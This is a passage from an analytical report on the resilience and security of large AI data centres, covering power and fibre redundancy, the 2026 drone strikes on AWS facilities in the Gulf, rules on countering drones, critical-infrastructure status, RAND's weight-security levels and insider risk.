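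Neither Arctic break would necessarily have cut off a campus at STAK's site, because Quintillion's other line runs overland to Fairbanks. Crews can usually repair a land cable within hours or days. The undersea cable matters to STAK only as a possible second route. The two breaks have kept it out of service for about a tenth of the time since it opened at the end of 2017.

Even a cable this unreliable would be a useful backup. If the land line failed for 17 hours a year and the two failed independently, both would be down at the same time for less than two hours a year. After the 2025 break, Quintillion buried the repaired section deeper and planned another land route across the North Slope. GCI bought the company in November 2026 and says the deal will speed up repairs (Krishnan (2026), in *GCI Completes Acquisition of Quintillion*).

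If its fibre failed, a training site could stay in touch with its owner by satellite. At one gigabit per second, sending the finished weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours, and sending a full checkpoint would take 31 hours. Training could continue in the meantime if the data were already on site, but the site could not serve a large number of users.

### Waiting for new equipment

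A transformer failure can last far longer than a storm, because manufacturers build large transformers to order. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, and at 144 weeks for transformers that connect power stations to high-voltage lines. A site that loses one of five equal transformers, and has no spare, loses 200 MW of computing. On Project Jupiter's figures, that costs $2.9 million a day, or $2.6 billion over 128 weeks. Losses of that size would justify paying a very high price for a second-hand transformer, but keeping a spare on site would be much cheaper, probably less than $20 million.

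Large turbines are also slow to replace, because buyers already wait several years for new ones. Repairs are usually faster. Many smaller turbines derive from aircraft engines, and a crew can swap the core of one in a few days if the manufacturer has a spare. A site with many small turbines loses less power when one fails, and may recover sooner, than a site with a few large ones, but it burns more gas. A remote site should keep more spare parts than one near a city, because specialists and heavy equipment may take days to arrive.

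### What does an outage cost?

Training can stop and resume from the last checkpoint. On average, a failure comes halfway between two saves, so the time lost is

length of the outage + half the time between saves + time to restart.

Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure but uses up computing time. If each save stops the chips for one minute and failures come once a day, or every 1,440 minutes, the best interval is about √(2 × 1 × 1,440) = 54 minutes. If restarting takes an hour, a five-minute power cut then delays training by about an hour and a half, which would cost around $0.9 million at Jupiter's prices. A full day's outage delays it by about 25 and a half hours, at a cost of about $15 million. Neither would ruin the project, and the model would be about a day late at most.

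Inference is harder to postpone. A company can send its users' requests to another site, but only if that site has spare chips. The American Security Project argues that such capacity is scarce and that the government increasingly depends on it. It counts more than 440 public-sector uses of AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on citizens or national security. These uses are a good reason to plan for outages, but the count does not show how many would stop if one campus lost power.

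Services that must keep running may need only a small part of a campus. Running 10 MW of computers for a week takes about 116,000 gallons of diesel, which is easy to store, compared with 11.6 million gallons for the whole gigawatt. An owner could therefore back up a military or emergency service without backing up every training run on the same campus. Diesel won't keep the service connected if the fibre fails, so the service also needs a working copy at another site.

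### Does having its own power make a site more secure?

On-site power protects a data centre from some failures. A blackout in a distant city won't reach an off-grid site, and the grid operator can't cut its power to keep other customers supplied. In an emergency, grid operators can also ask the Department of Energy for authority to order grid-connected data centres onto their back-up generators as a last resort (Skinner, in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*).

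A site that leaves the grid relies on one power station instead of hundreds, and that station usually has only one source of fuel. In Texas in 2021, an off-grid campus supplied by local wells could easily have lost its gas. A grid-connected campus might have done no better. If the grid operator had cut it off for the full 70 hours of the power cuts, it would have needed 4.9 million gallons of diesel for each gigawatt of load. In the storms of early 2026, the Texas grid kept running, so a campus connected to it would probably have needed no diesel.

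The safest design has both a grid connection and its own generators, with enough stored fuel to last through a storm. Stargate Abilene and Prometheus already combine the grid with on-site gas. A developer in a hurry could start with its own generators and connect to the grid later, so that only the back-up is delayed. STAK has no such grid within reach, so it would have to rely on stored fuel and a second source of gas.

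## What happened when data centres were attacked in war?

Iranian drones reached the Gulf before sunrise on March 1, 2026 and hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third in Bahrain was damaged the same morning. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, nobody had used physical weapons against the public cloud before. A storm or a broken cable usually leaves a data centre's computers intact, so the site can restart once its fuel or connection returns. The drones did lasting damage, and six months later AWS announced that it could not recover some customers' data.

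### What Iran hit and what it claimed to hit

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Most of the Iranian claims about data centres come from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The table shows which events others have confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
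|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE, and another strikes close to an AWS site in Bahrain | AWS |
| Late March | The war disrupts AWS in Bahrain again | AWS |
| April 1 and 5 | Fires at company premises in Bahrain after Iranian attacks | Bahrain's interior ministry, which named no company |
| April 2 | The IRGC says it struck Oracle in Dubai and "destroyed" an Amazon site in Bahrain | Nobody |
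| April 4 | Debris from an interception hits an Oracle building in Dubai | Dubai's authorities |
| April | A second group of AWS data centres in Bahrain fails | AWS, which gave few details |
| July 21 | The IRGC says cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main data site in Bahrain | Nobody |

Even the confirmed events took time to come out. AWS first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one of its UAE sites. The company took nearly 36 hours to blame drones, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

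According to a RUSI analysis, Iran very probably aimed at the UAE data centres, since its drones can easily hit buildings that large and its other strikes in the Gulf were fairly precise. The analysis suggests three motives. The strikes damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, interfered with ordinary people's lives, and might have disrupted military computing. The military motive is the weakest, because Iran probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings. That lack of knowledge also bears on whether the strikes were lawful.

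The Oracle case is less clear. On March 31 the IRGC named 18 companies and threatened to hit one of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). The list included Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, but also a bank, an aircraft maker and the Emirati AI company G42. Two days later the IRGC said it had carried out the threat (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026)). Dubai's media office said the Oracle claim was false (Khaleej Times' *'Fake news'* (2026)), then reported on April 4 that debris had fallen on the front of an Oracle building without hurting anyone (Iran International's *Oracle building hit by debris after Dubai interception, authorities say* (2026)).

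Dubai's denial deserves some suspicion too, because the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian strikes, according to the German broadcaster DW. Still, the only confirmed damage to Oracle is to the outside of a building, and the authorities did not say whether that building held a data centre. Iran published its list before the damage and left Amazon out, although an Iranian news agency had included AWS in an earlier list in March. In their Modern War Institute essay, Vogt and Kollars present damage to an Oracle data centre as fact and wrongly state that Iran published the list afterwards, with AWS on it.

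The July claim is the hardest to check. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that fighting had resumed that month and that the IRGC called the attack revenge for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Amazon did not comment, and neither American nor Bahraini officials confirmed the attack. AWS's status page showed its Bahrain region as unavailable, but the region had been unavailable for months. Some later articles still treat the missile strike as fact.

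### Fire, water and lost power

AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. Such damage can let a small warhead disable much more of a data centre than it hits. Servers untouched by the explosion stop when the equipment that powers them fails, and water can ruin electronics well away from the fire. Structural damage can also delay repairs, because engineers may have to declare the building safe before anyone can go in.

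By the evening of March 2, two of the three groups of data centres in AWS's UAE region were badly impaired, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). At least 25 AWS services were down across the UAE and Bahrain, and 34 more were running poorly. The affected services included those that rent out computers, store files and run databases. Customers also had trouble with the console they use to manage their systems, which they might have needed to move those systems elsewhere.

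The attacks disrupted banking and consumer apps. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, which the bank blamed on a regional IT disruption without naming AWS. The ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay had outages or slowdowns. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, lost its website and had to restore missing data by hand from local systems. It and the apps came back within days by moving to AWS data centres elsewhere.

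The damaged regions had not recovered by April 30, when AWS said that the UAE region could not "reliably support customer applications", although some workloads there still ran normally (Mobile Europe). AWS gave a similar warning for Bahrain, stopped billing in both regions and expected repairs to take several months (The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*).

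Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that both regions were still offline in mid-September. AWS then announced the permanent loss of any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE groups. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that AWS has not revealed how much data it lost or how many customers were affected. AWS is still working on the rest of the UAE region and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

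AWS has not explained why the repairs are taking so long. Long waits for electrical equipment may be part of the reason, and renewed fighting in July gave the company little incentive to install new servers quickly. AWS could also afford to wait, since it took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter even though both regions were down and it was not charging customers there (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). If Iran wanted to hurt Amazon's finances, it failed, but the strikes did harm many of Amazon's customers in the Gulf.

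### Why several buildings were not enough

AWS plans for the loss of a data centre by dividing each region into at least three *availability zones*, groups of data centres separate enough that an ordinary fire or power failure should affect only one zone. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that losing a single data centre would matter little to Amazon, but that losing several could leave too little capacity to handle the work.

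All the zones in a region are within 100 km of one another. This helps databases that keep identical copies in several places, because they have to wait for each copy to confirm every change. At 100 km the wait is about a millisecond, while a copy 5,000 km away would add 50 milliseconds to every change. Operators usually update the distant copy a little later and accept that a disaster could destroy the last few seconds or minutes of data.

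But anyone who can strike one zone can usually strike another 100 km away. Suppose the chance of war is 1 percent a year, and in a war each of three zones has a 30 percent chance of destruction, independently of the others. The chance that a war destroys at least two is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

which makes the yearly risk 0.22 percent, or about once in 460 years. Each zone's own risk is 0.3 percent a year. An engineer who knew that figure but assumed that the zones always fail independently would expect to lose two of them in the same year only once in 37,000 years. The inputs are invented, but they show how a shared danger can make a double loss 80 times more likely than it looks. An attacker who deliberately picks one company's buildings makes it likelier still.

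Storage can fail in the same way. Suppose a service splits each file into two halves, calculates a third piece from them and stores one piece in each of three zones. This takes half as much space as three full copies, and any two pieces are enough to rebuild the file if one zone is lost. If two zones are destroyed, the remaining piece is not enough. AWS's real systems are more complicated, but the company said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ stands for availability zone).

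The design may still have helped in the UAE. AWS has announced permanent losses there only for data that customers kept in a single zone, and it is still trying to recover data stored across the region. The UAE's third zone also kept running at first, though some of its services failed because they depended on the other two.

The customers who recovered fastest had a copy in another country or could still reach their data and move it. In the first days, AWS told customers to restore from distant back-ups, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported. Some could not easily do so because data residency laws forbid them to keep certain data abroad. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes their choice as one between risking a missile strike at home and risking a heavy fine for a foreign back-up, and says governments may have to change the laws.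 One solution is a "data embassy" like the one Estonia set up in Luxembourg years before the war, which holds copies of important state data and remains under Estonian control.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The strikes also put a much larger project at risk. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). G42 leads the project with American partners. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, was to serve OpenAI and cost about $30 billion. In an April 2026 video that included satellite images of the construction site, an Iranian military spokesman threatened to destroy Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iran's power plants (w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026)).

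By September OpenAI still had not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. The war may not be the reason, because OpenAI has also pulled back from Stargate sites in other countries. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is reportedly no longer called Stargate, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. OpenAI said it was making good progress in the UAE.

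OpenAI does not need a gigawatt of data centre capacity in the UAE to do business there. In November it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one for a service that helps officials check permit applications. That service already runs on chips in UAE data centres, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Reuters reported in September that the UAE would probably replace its planned ten-square-mile campus with several smaller sites around the country (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Officials were considering underground halls, air defences, blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. The most sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, might be built inside mountains. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether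 anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost (Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026)).

Two of those people expected the first phase to go ahead with some changes (凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026)), and so far they have been right. On December 8 G42's data centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test them (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate (Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026)). The war seems to have changed the plans for the remaining 4 GW much more than the plans for the first buildings.

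Splitting the campus would probably reduce computing performance only slightly, since fast fibre can link sites for training. It would stop one damaged power station or substation from shutting down every site. But the whole country is within Iran's range, so splitting it would reduce the damage from each hit more than it would reduce the chance of being hit.

Building a data centre underground costs little compared with the chips inside it. Survival Condo, which sells bunkers, told Semafor that a shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million, about twice as much as a similar building above ground (*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). If it could hold 100 MW of AI computing, worth about $3 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, the shelter would add less than 7 percent to that cost. Heat is a harder problem, because a buried data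 centre gives off as much as any other and needs coolers on the surface. A strike on the coolers would stop the chips but not destroy them, which would be much less serious than what happened to AWS.

### Are investors leaving the Gulf?

Other projects in the region are going ahead. Latitude Media, an energy news site, lists Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment in the UAE, Google's $10 billion partnership with the Saudi state-backed company Humain, and a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. All were still under construction in the month after the first strikes. In September Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion and that its plans for more than 6 GW were on schedule.

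The Middle East Institute counts 8 to 10 GW of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Its conclusion that Iran failed to frighten investors away is probably too confident, because most of these commitments date from before the war and a company with half-finished buildings has good reasons to finish them. New contracts would be better evidence, but in September there was still no OpenAI lease, the most important of them. Soon after the strikes, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) more cautiously forecast that the UAE would keep investing, partly outside its own territory, and that Europe would gain from businesses that wanted their data in more places.

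AI companies also find it hard to leave the Gulf because its state funds help pay for data centres and AI developers elsewhere. A company that wants an Emirati investor for a data centre in Texas may hesitate to cancel a campus in Abu Dhabi.

### Which computing should go abroad?

American companies already run AI in many countries, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) accepts that they will continue. It examines which kinds of computing the United States should allow in which countries, and on what terms. The paper opens a nine-month research project, so it raises more questions than it answers. Google's charitable arm helps fund the project, and Google has a large deal in Saudi Arabia, but this does not seem to have made the paper less wary of building abroad.

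Its legal concern is that a data centre is subject to the laws of the country it is in. Even a friendly government may have the power to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. A contract can promise American control of the site, but the host's police and courts are close enough to enforce local law there.

One worry is that a host country could use the data centres to put pressure on Washington in a dispute. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that AI data centres will ever be so concentrated. The UAE's leverage depends on the size of the Abu Dhabi campus. At 5 GW, the campus would equal about a quarter of the capacity of all the sites in Epoch AI's database, but the 200 MW now built equals 1 percent, too little to give the UAE much leverage. The United States also has leverage over the UAE, which needs American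 permission to buy more chips.

A host country such as the UAE can promise not to read a company's data, but it has no such control over whether Iran attacks. Brookings also warns that the United States might end up making new military commitments to defend data centres abroad.

One compromise is to train models at home and run them abroad, near their users. The backers of the Abu Dhabi campus promise fast service to nearly half the world's population, though much inference does not need fast responses. Running a model abroad also means putting its weights there, so keeping training at home protects the training hardware and methods but not unreleased weights.

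A stricter rule would allow only models whose weights anyone can download, or older models whose theft would do little harm. This would remove most of the danger of theft, but local services could still fail in a war. The campus would also be much less attractive to the host, which wants the best models.

### What carries over to Utah or Lapland?

Losing a large AI training site would have different effects from losing the AWS sites, which ran general cloud services. Fewer people would notice at first, because banks and delivery apps do not depend on a training run. The data would also be easier to save, because an owner could keep a recent checkpoint on another continent. Replacing the computing power would be much harder, because very few places could take over the work of a gigawatt of AI chips, whereas AWS's customers moved to Europe because they could rent ordinary servers there.

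Distance protects most North American sites far more than it protects sites in the Gulf. The table uses approximate distances. It assumes that a propeller drone flies at 185 km/h with a maximum range of 2,000 km, and that a cruise missile flies at 800 km/h.

| Site | Nearest possible attacker | Distance | Drone flight | Cruise missile flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | Iran | 250 km | 80 minutes | 19 minutes |
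| Rovaniemi, Finnish Lapland | Russia | 170 km | 55 minutes | 13 minutes |
| STAK Energy, North Slope | Russia | 1,000 km | 5.4 hours | 75 minutes |
| Wonder Valley, Alberta | Russia | 2,900 km | Out of range | 3.6 hours |
| Stratos, Utah | Russia | 4,400 km | Out of range | 5.5 hours |

These flight times are the most warning a site would get. Low-flying drones and missiles can be hard to detect, and an attacker could launch missiles from a submarine or bomber much closer to the target. A ballistic missile would cross the Gulf in minutes and reach Utah from Russia in about half an hour.

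Lapland is closer to Russia than Abu Dhabi is to Iran, so cold northern Europe is not automatically safer than the Gulf. The main protection for Finland, Sweden and Norway is their NATO membership, since an attack on one of them could mean war with the whole alliance. Vogt and Kollars still think Russia might strike or seize data centres in the Nordic north as part of a larger campaign against NATO. They expect national borders to protect data centres in North America from all but the most aggressive attacks. Iran hit American companies in the Gulf partly because it could not reach them in America, which is a good reason to assess the danger to an overseas campus separately.

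Good air defence reduces the danger but does not remove it. Early in the war, the UAE had stopped more than 1,500 drones and nearly 300 missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *Dubai says building hit by debris from intercepted attack*. If it stopped 95 percent of the drones, about 80 got through, and a single drone can put a building out of action. Debris from intercepted weapons can also do damage. Few industrial sites in North America have their own air defence, so a weapon that reached North America would face less resistance near its target.

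Range matters less if the attacker is already inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones smuggled in on trucks. A government or a terrorist group could try something similar in North America without owning long-range missiles. Existing security at data centres would not help much, because guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders. Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Egypt Independent that protection had mostly focused on cyberattacks.

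Sabotage short of war is the danger most relevant to remote sites. A campus with one pipeline and one or two fibre routes depends on equipment spread over many kilometres, which nobody can guard everywhere. Cutting off its gas would stop the chips without damaging them, so the result would be more like a bad winter outage than the destruction in Bahrain. The owner might not know it was an attack. Investigators in the Baltic Sea have struggled to prove whether ships damaged undersea cables on purpose, and a government that cannot prove sabotage will find it hard to punish anyone for it.

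## Does distance from cities make a site safer, and who protects it?

Distance from cities protects a site from people who turn up by chance, and it means fewer people nearby are at risk if someone attacks. It does little to stop a determined attacker and nothing to stop one who attacks over the network. A remote site also needs its own guards, because the nearest police may be half an hour away. However, American law does not allow private guards to bring down a drone.

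### Intruders and long fences

A data centre in a city may have a public street along its wall. On Christmas Day 2020 a man blew up a motorhome beside an AT&T building in central Nashville, and the damage disrupted phone service, including emergency calls, in several states. A campus with a kilometre of its own land on every side keeps public roads at least that far from its buildings. Strangers are also easier to notice in an empty landscape, but few passers-by will be there to report them, so someone has to be watching.

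Fencing a large remote site costs little compared with building the campus. If each site were square, Wonder Valley's 7,000 acres would need 21 km of fence and STAK's 715 acres on the North Slope would need 7 km. Wonder Valley has about ten times as much land but would need only about three times as much fence. At an assumed $1,000 a metre, including cameras and sensors, the longer fence would cost $21 million, less than 0.1 percent of the cost of a 1 GW campus.

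A fence only delays intruders. Guards can stop them if

time from detection to target > time for guards to arrive.

An intruder would take 12 minutes to cross a kilometre of open ground on foot, or one minute in a car at 60 km/h. Guards based on the site could catch the intruder on foot and, with barriers in the road, the one in the car. Police driving from Deadhorse, 26 miles from STAK's site, would take at least half an hour and arrive too late to stop either.

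Keeping one guard post filled day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave. Ten posts would need 50 guards, who would cost $7.5 million a year at $150,000 each. That is a small expense for the owner of a gigawatt of chips. Finding the guards would be harder than paying them, since STAK expects only 50 to 150 staff to run its campus, and almost all the guards would have to fly in and live on site.

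### Threats inside the United States

Americans are more likely than foreign agents to attack a data centre in the United States, according to the American Security Project. In 2021 a Texan pleaded guilty to planning to blow up an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia. The think tank also reports, without saying where or when, that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data centre, and moving the data centre to a remote area would not have protected that home.

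Surveys show that the industry is worried about security, but not exactly which threats worry it. In 2026, 61 percent of respondents to a survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, ranked human threats among their top concerns, compared with 58 percent for ransomware. The American Security Project reports that 61 percent see physical security as a leading threat, apparently citing the same survey. But AFCOM's category covers people inside and outside the company, so it could include an employee who copies files without damaging anything. AFCOM also found that 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the past one to two years, which is a better sign of concern about physical attacks.

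The FBI has increased its outreach to data centre operators about physical and digital threats. On April 29, 2026, experts told a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee that the federal government should do more to prevent attacks. One of them, retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery, said the resilience of data centres deserved as much attention as the debate over building them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would normally lead this work. It had been studying how a data centre failure might spread to hospitals and other services, but a partial government shutdown had stopped the study.

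### Who may stop a drone?

Distance from cities gives a site some protection against small drones. Most cheap drones fly only a few kilometres from their pilot, and a pilot would have few places to go unnoticed near a remote site. Stopping a drone is also safer there, because debris or radio jamming would affect few people.

The owner of an American site may not stop drones, though. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and communications law forbids private jamming. For years only the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security could lawfully stop drones, mostly at their own facilities and at designated events. In December 2025 Congress extended the power to state and local police who complete federal training, for certain events and sites. Private guards still lack that power, but they may watch for drones with radar and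 cameras, move people indoors and call the police.

This arrangement suits a stadium better than a data centre at a remote gas field. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers 10 km in ten minutes, and a small rural police force may have no trained officer on duty, or no trained officers at all. The simplest solution would be for the owner to pay for trained police officers at the campus, if the local force agreed. Otherwise the site depends on passive protection, such as screens over outdoor equipment.

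Only the armed forces can stop missiles and large military drones. Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by an F-16. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, watches for such attacks in North America, but it does not keep interceptors beside private buildings. The Posse Comitatus Act, a federal law, generally keeps American soldiers out of ordinary police work. A governor can send the state's National Guard to a threatened site, but this takes time and is hard to sustain for years.

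A remote location would do little to protect the site from a missile, but it could save many lives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends putting large AI data centres in remote places for this reason. It calls this *city avoidance*, a principle taken from the Cold War, when the superpowers placed missile silos far from large populations. A strike on Colossus 2 could kill people across a neighbourhood of Memphis, while one on STAK's campus would mainly endanger its staff. But an attacker might be more willing to strike a site where so few people would die.

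### Does critical infrastructure status help?

Governments use critical infrastructure status to decide which private facilities get official help and which must meet security rules. The basic document in the United States, a 2024 presidential memorandum called NSM-22, lists 16 sectors and assigns a federal agency to each. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the memorandum designated data centres as a critical part of American infrastructure. The American Security Project says they have no designation, but the two sources mostly disagree about what counts as a designation. Many data centres belong to a listed sector such as information technology, but they have no sector of their own, so several agencies share responsibility for them.

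| | Status of data centres | Main security duties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Spread over several of the 16 critical sectors | No general federal rules on guards or staff vetting, though federal cloud systems must meet some |
| United Kingdom | Critical national infrastructure since September 2024 | A bill introduced in November 2025 sets cybersecurity and reporting duties for larger sites |
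| European Union | Part of the critical "digital infrastructure" sector | Providers must manage cyber and physical risks and report serious incidents |

The EU's main cybersecurity directive covers companies that provide data centre services, but not data centres that a company owns and runs only for its own use. A developer that trains AI models on its own campus might therefore escape duties that would apply to a much smaller site renting space to local businesses.

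The American Security Project wants Congress to make AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security. CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Claroty, also favours the designation, though Claroty would gain from new rules. A single responsible agency would probably help after an attack, because the operator would know whom to call. But the designation would not bring police closer to a remote site or let its guards stop drones. The Trump administration had given no sign by April that it wanted security rules specific to data centres, so their owners still decide how much protection to buy.

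Developers make many of those decisions when they buy the land. SIA (2026), the security industry's trade association, says security staff should help choose a site before the owner buys or leases it. A developer looking for stranded gas will often have chosen the location before consulting them.

### Attacks over the network

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Anthropic confirmed that the agents had limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems. The exposed data included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages, according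 to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

Anthropic would have lost the same files even if all its chips had been on the North Slope. The company says that the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, that its monitoring noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The incident is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because it does not show whether they would have withstood an attacker trying to steal them. But it does show how such an attacker could begin, since pay records and internal messages would help a spy work out which employees can reach the weights and how to deceive or bribe them.

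A remote site with its own power plant may even be easier to disrupt over the network than one in a city. Its owner has to protect the control systems for the turbines and gas supply, as well as those for the cooling, fire suppression and door locks that every data centre has. Specialists live far away, so the owner will be tempted to let contractors service the equipment over the internet. CyberScoop's essay warns that every such connection is a possible way in for attackers.

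The gas supplier is another possible target. According to the American Security Project, the FBI identified about 200 American organisations that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into, including 13 gas pipeline operators. The same group spent ten months inside a small-town electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. A very large company can defend its own network well and still depend on a local supplier with hardly any IT staff.

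### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual standard for protecting model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should defeat. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds for buildings and staff |
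|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The normal security of a cloud data centre, and basic training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, a log of visitors and regular training |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices, and a programme to detect disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | More guards, a record of every entry, no devices near the weights and occasional tests of staff integrity |
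| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, strict device inspections and a completely isolated network |

RAND also asks for independent layers of protection, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a mountain site with poor network security would still be at a low level. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher one. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

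Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company met SL3. A 2025 talk, *Security*, estimated that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, and that a few had started on parts of SL4. These are outsiders' estimates, because the companies do not publish enough detail for anyone to check.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that one kind of SL5 site can be built today with proven technology. This claim covers only sites that run finished models, not sites that train new ones. The sites would have fixed software, few connections, strict limits on who may enter, and special devices that let data pass in one direction only. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency services, and its next step is detailed design and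 a prototype.

In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force focus mainly on training sites. The Task Force is a non-profit group that works with AI companies and wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They concentrate on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because owners cannot add them quickly once the danger is obvious.

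Under the draft, the computers sit in sealed zones that follow American rules for rooms holding top-secret intelligence. The zones normally have no windows, and people enter through a small chamber whose second door opens only after the first has closed. Shielding keeps in radio signals that a nearby spy could use to learn what the computers are doing. A large empty site also helps by keeping spies farther away.

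Its alarm rules are harder for a remote site to meet. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if secret material is lying open in the zone, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Weights in use on thousands of chips cannot practically be locked in containers, so the five-minute rule seems to apply. Only guards who live or work on the site could meet it.

Other bodies are also writing guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the common security standards were not designed for AI training. For instance, they include too little guidance on protecting checkpoints. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July and took comments until September 25. Neither document is binding on operators.

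### Insiders and a small workforce

Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project suggest that breaches by insiders are five times as common as breaches by outsiders. Insiders already have passes, so fences and empty land do not keep them out. The risk they pose depends on how many people have access, how well the owner knows them and whether anyone is watching.

Remoteness protects a site a little from intruders, since few people visit casually, but it increases the risk from insiders. The owner has a small pool of electricians and technicians to hire from, and may be reluctant to reject a doubtful applicant if the post would otherwise stay empty. If rotating crews live together in a camp, workers might notice when a colleague is in trouble, but boredom and resentment could also cause problems.

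The draft SL5 standard would make the staffing problem worse. Anyone without the highest of five clearance levels, including the engineers who service the equipment, would need a constant escort in the sealed zones. At least two people with that clearance would have to be present at all times.

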